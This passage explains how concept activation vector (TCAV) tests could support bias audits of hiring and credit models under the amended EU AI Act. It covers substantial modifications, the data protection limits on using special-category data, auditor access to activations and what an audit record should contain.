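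Article 72 requires a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. The July amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a single template and instead requires it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Until then, providers have little official help in deciding what to measure, but they can include TCAV.

Dussert (2026) argues in *Who judges the judges?*, a preprint about monitoring language models, that a single assessment goes out of date even if nobody changes the model, because people start using it in new ways. A provider who repeats TCAV on a fixed set of class inputs would miss this change in use. Running the test on recent inputs as well would show whether the score differs for current users.

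### When an update requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of hiring and credit systems carry out this assessment without an outside body. Notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries designate for such assessments, take part in assessing some biometric systems and some regulated products, although the Commission can extend their role. Article 43 does not support Verma and colleagues' statement that notified bodies evaluate hiring systems through external audits.

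Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples, but does not mention fine-tuning or new training data. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification.

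A changed TCAV score does not by itself show whether a modification is substantial. If the score changed because the auditor collected new concept examples, the system is the same and needs no new assessment, though the provider may have to correct its documentation. In the invented comparison of two models and two sets of photos, the update accounted for only 0.02 of the 0.20 drop, so the drop would be a poor reason to call the update substantial. An update could also make the system less accurate without changing the score, so a stable score does not show that the update is harmless.

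Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could use this description to specify the concept tests that each later version must pass, including the layers and the fitting method. The recital describes these systems as adapting automatically, so it is less clear whether the rule covers a model that its developer retrains by hand twice a year.

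The high-risk duties apply to a hiring model already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. If public authorities are meant to use the model, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A vendor therefore has a reason to call an update minor, and measurements from before and after the update could help a regulator check that description.

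### Collecting examples of protected characteristics

To fit a vector for ethnicity, an organisation needs examples with ethnicity labels. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions. Gender and age are not special categories, so photos of women raise fewer legal difficulties, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply.

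The July amendment put an exception for bias detection into a new Article 4a, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes in full. The Act's earlier exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and providers of other AI systems and models. It already applies, so providers can look for bias before the high-risk duties begin. They may use special categories only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under six conditions:

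- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
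- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition on synthetic data is hard to meet for text. Nejadgholi and colleagues built their concept vectors for the toxicity filter from artificial sentences, so a provider would have to explain why a similar audit needs messages from real people. The provider would have a stronger case for using real photos, because generated faces may differ from real ones in style, and that difference could affect the vector.

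The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent a provider from giving the examples to an outside auditor, but the auditor could send code for the provider to run on them. Article 4a covers only providers and deployers, so an independent researcher would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of volunteers.

The deletion rule conflicts with the advice to keep every version of a concept dataset. A provider that has to delete its spring examples before the autumn audit can still separate the effect of the model update from the effect of the new examples if it has kept the spring model. Providers should therefore take particular care to keep old models.

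One advantage of TCAV over outcome statistics is that it requires ethnicity labels only for the examples used to compute the vector. The applicants who serve as class inputs do not have to disclose their ethnicity, whereas an employer comparing invitation rates by ethnicity has to know or estimate it for its applicants. A small set of volunteers might be enough to compute the vector, but the vector would then depend on who volunteered.

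### The Alan Turing Institute's guidance

The Alan Turing Institute's guide recommends CAVs for "systematic bias detection and compliance verification" in hiring audits. For lending, it suggests using them to provide "regulatory-compliant explanations", with "precise sensitivity scores" for concepts such as debt-to-income ratio, employment stability and length of credit history.

The same guide lists five limitations:

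- Good examples can be hard to obtain for abstract or subjective concepts.
- The method assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction that a linear boundary can find, which may not be true.
- Results depend heavily on the layer.
- The cost grows with the size of the model and the number of concepts, although FastCAV reduces it.
- Interpreting the scores takes expertise in the field.

The claims are hard to reconcile with these limitations. A score that depends heavily on the layer is not a precise measurement, even if it is reported to many decimal places. "Compliance verification" would also require a legal standard for an acceptable score, which the AI Act does not set. At most, a score could help a provider argue that it looked for bias.

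A lender usually doesn't need a concept vector to test the effect of debt-to-income ratio, because the ratio is a number in the application that the lender can change to see whether the decision changes. The TCAV score also summarizes many applicants, so the lender cannot use it to explain why it refused a loan to one of them. Employment stability is better suited to a concept vector because it may depend on several parts of an application, but people can reasonably disagree about which careers count as stable.

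The guide's list does not mention the random variation between draws of comparison examples, the effect of model updates, or the difference between sensitivity and unequal outcomes, all of which matter for repeated audits. The resources the guide lists are research papers about the method, not reports of completed audits. The classifier audits described earlier were also research projects rather than examinations by a regulator.

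### Access to activations

TCAV requires a layer's activations and the gradients of the output. An outside auditor who, like most customers, can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot compute a TCAV score. The auditor could fit a vector on an openly available model instead, but the result would describe that model, and the vector could not simply be transferred to the provider's model.

The amended Act gives several organisations some access:

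| Who needs access | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A company that takes over the provider's duties, for example by turning another company's system into a high-risk one | Technical documentation, known limitations and "targeted technical access", including for testing |
| The provider of a high-risk system that uses another company's model | A written agreement with the supplier that specifies the necessary technical access |
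| The AI Office (the Commission's department for AI), for systems under its supervision | The power to order access to a system and explanations of it, and to appoint outside experts and auditors |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Information and documentation, through the authority that supervises the system |

These provisions do not mention activations. "Targeted technical access" could include them, but a supplier might offer only a test account. As an exception to the first row, the original provider does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

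The AI Office has the strongest powers, but mainly over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A national authority would normally oversee a specialist vendor's hiring model. Equality bodies can obtain existing documents through that authority, but the documents may not include a concept score if the provider never computed one.

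An auditor without direct access can ask the provider to run the test, but the auditor should choose the layers, examples and fitting method before seeing any results. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider tested the model it sells. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. Giving a trusted third party access would address this problem better than publishing a score alone.

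### What a record must contain

A record should include enough detail for someone else to calculate the same score from the same materials. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documenting their data as time-consuming and optional. For TCAV, a missing detail can make it impossible to interpret a later change in the score. The table uses invented entries to show what the record for the hiring model might contain.

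| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, with a saved copy of the weights and a list of the software used |
| Concept dataset version | "Female", version 4: 200 photos, their sources and dates, the labels and the labelling instructions |
| Comparison set | 2,000 photos of men, version 2, similar to the concept photos in clothing and setting |
| Class inputs | 1,000 applications from March 2026, with the rule for selecting them |
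| Layers | 8, 10 and 12, chosen before the test |
| Fitting method | Difference of averages, without rescaling the activations |
| Number of refits | 30, each with 100 concept photos and 100 comparison photos drawn at random, and the list of photos in each draw |
| Output and score | Share of positive sensitivities for the "invite" logit |
| Results | All 30 scores for each layer, their average and standard deviation, and the classifier's accuracy on held-out photos |

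If someone can edit a file without changing its version number, the record also needs a checksum, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Almost any edit changes this code. For a language model, the record needs the exact prompt, the tokens whose activations the analyst read and the answers whose probabilities the analyst compared. For a classifier such as an SVM, it needs every setting, including the strength of any penalty on large weights.

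The record should also include the 30 fitted vectors for each layer. The concept and comparison examples affect the score only through the vector, so anyone with the vectors, the old model and the class inputs can recalculate the scores after the provider deletes the examples. But they could not check whether the photos were well chosen or refit the vectors on a new model. A vector that averages over 100 photos is much less likely than the photos to identify a person, though the provider should still check whether data protection law applies to it.

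For systems under its supervision, the AI Office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance, while Article 4a requires the deletion of sensitive data after use. The record should therefore state which files the provider deleted, when, and under which rule, so that an auditor can tell a lawful deletion from a missing file.
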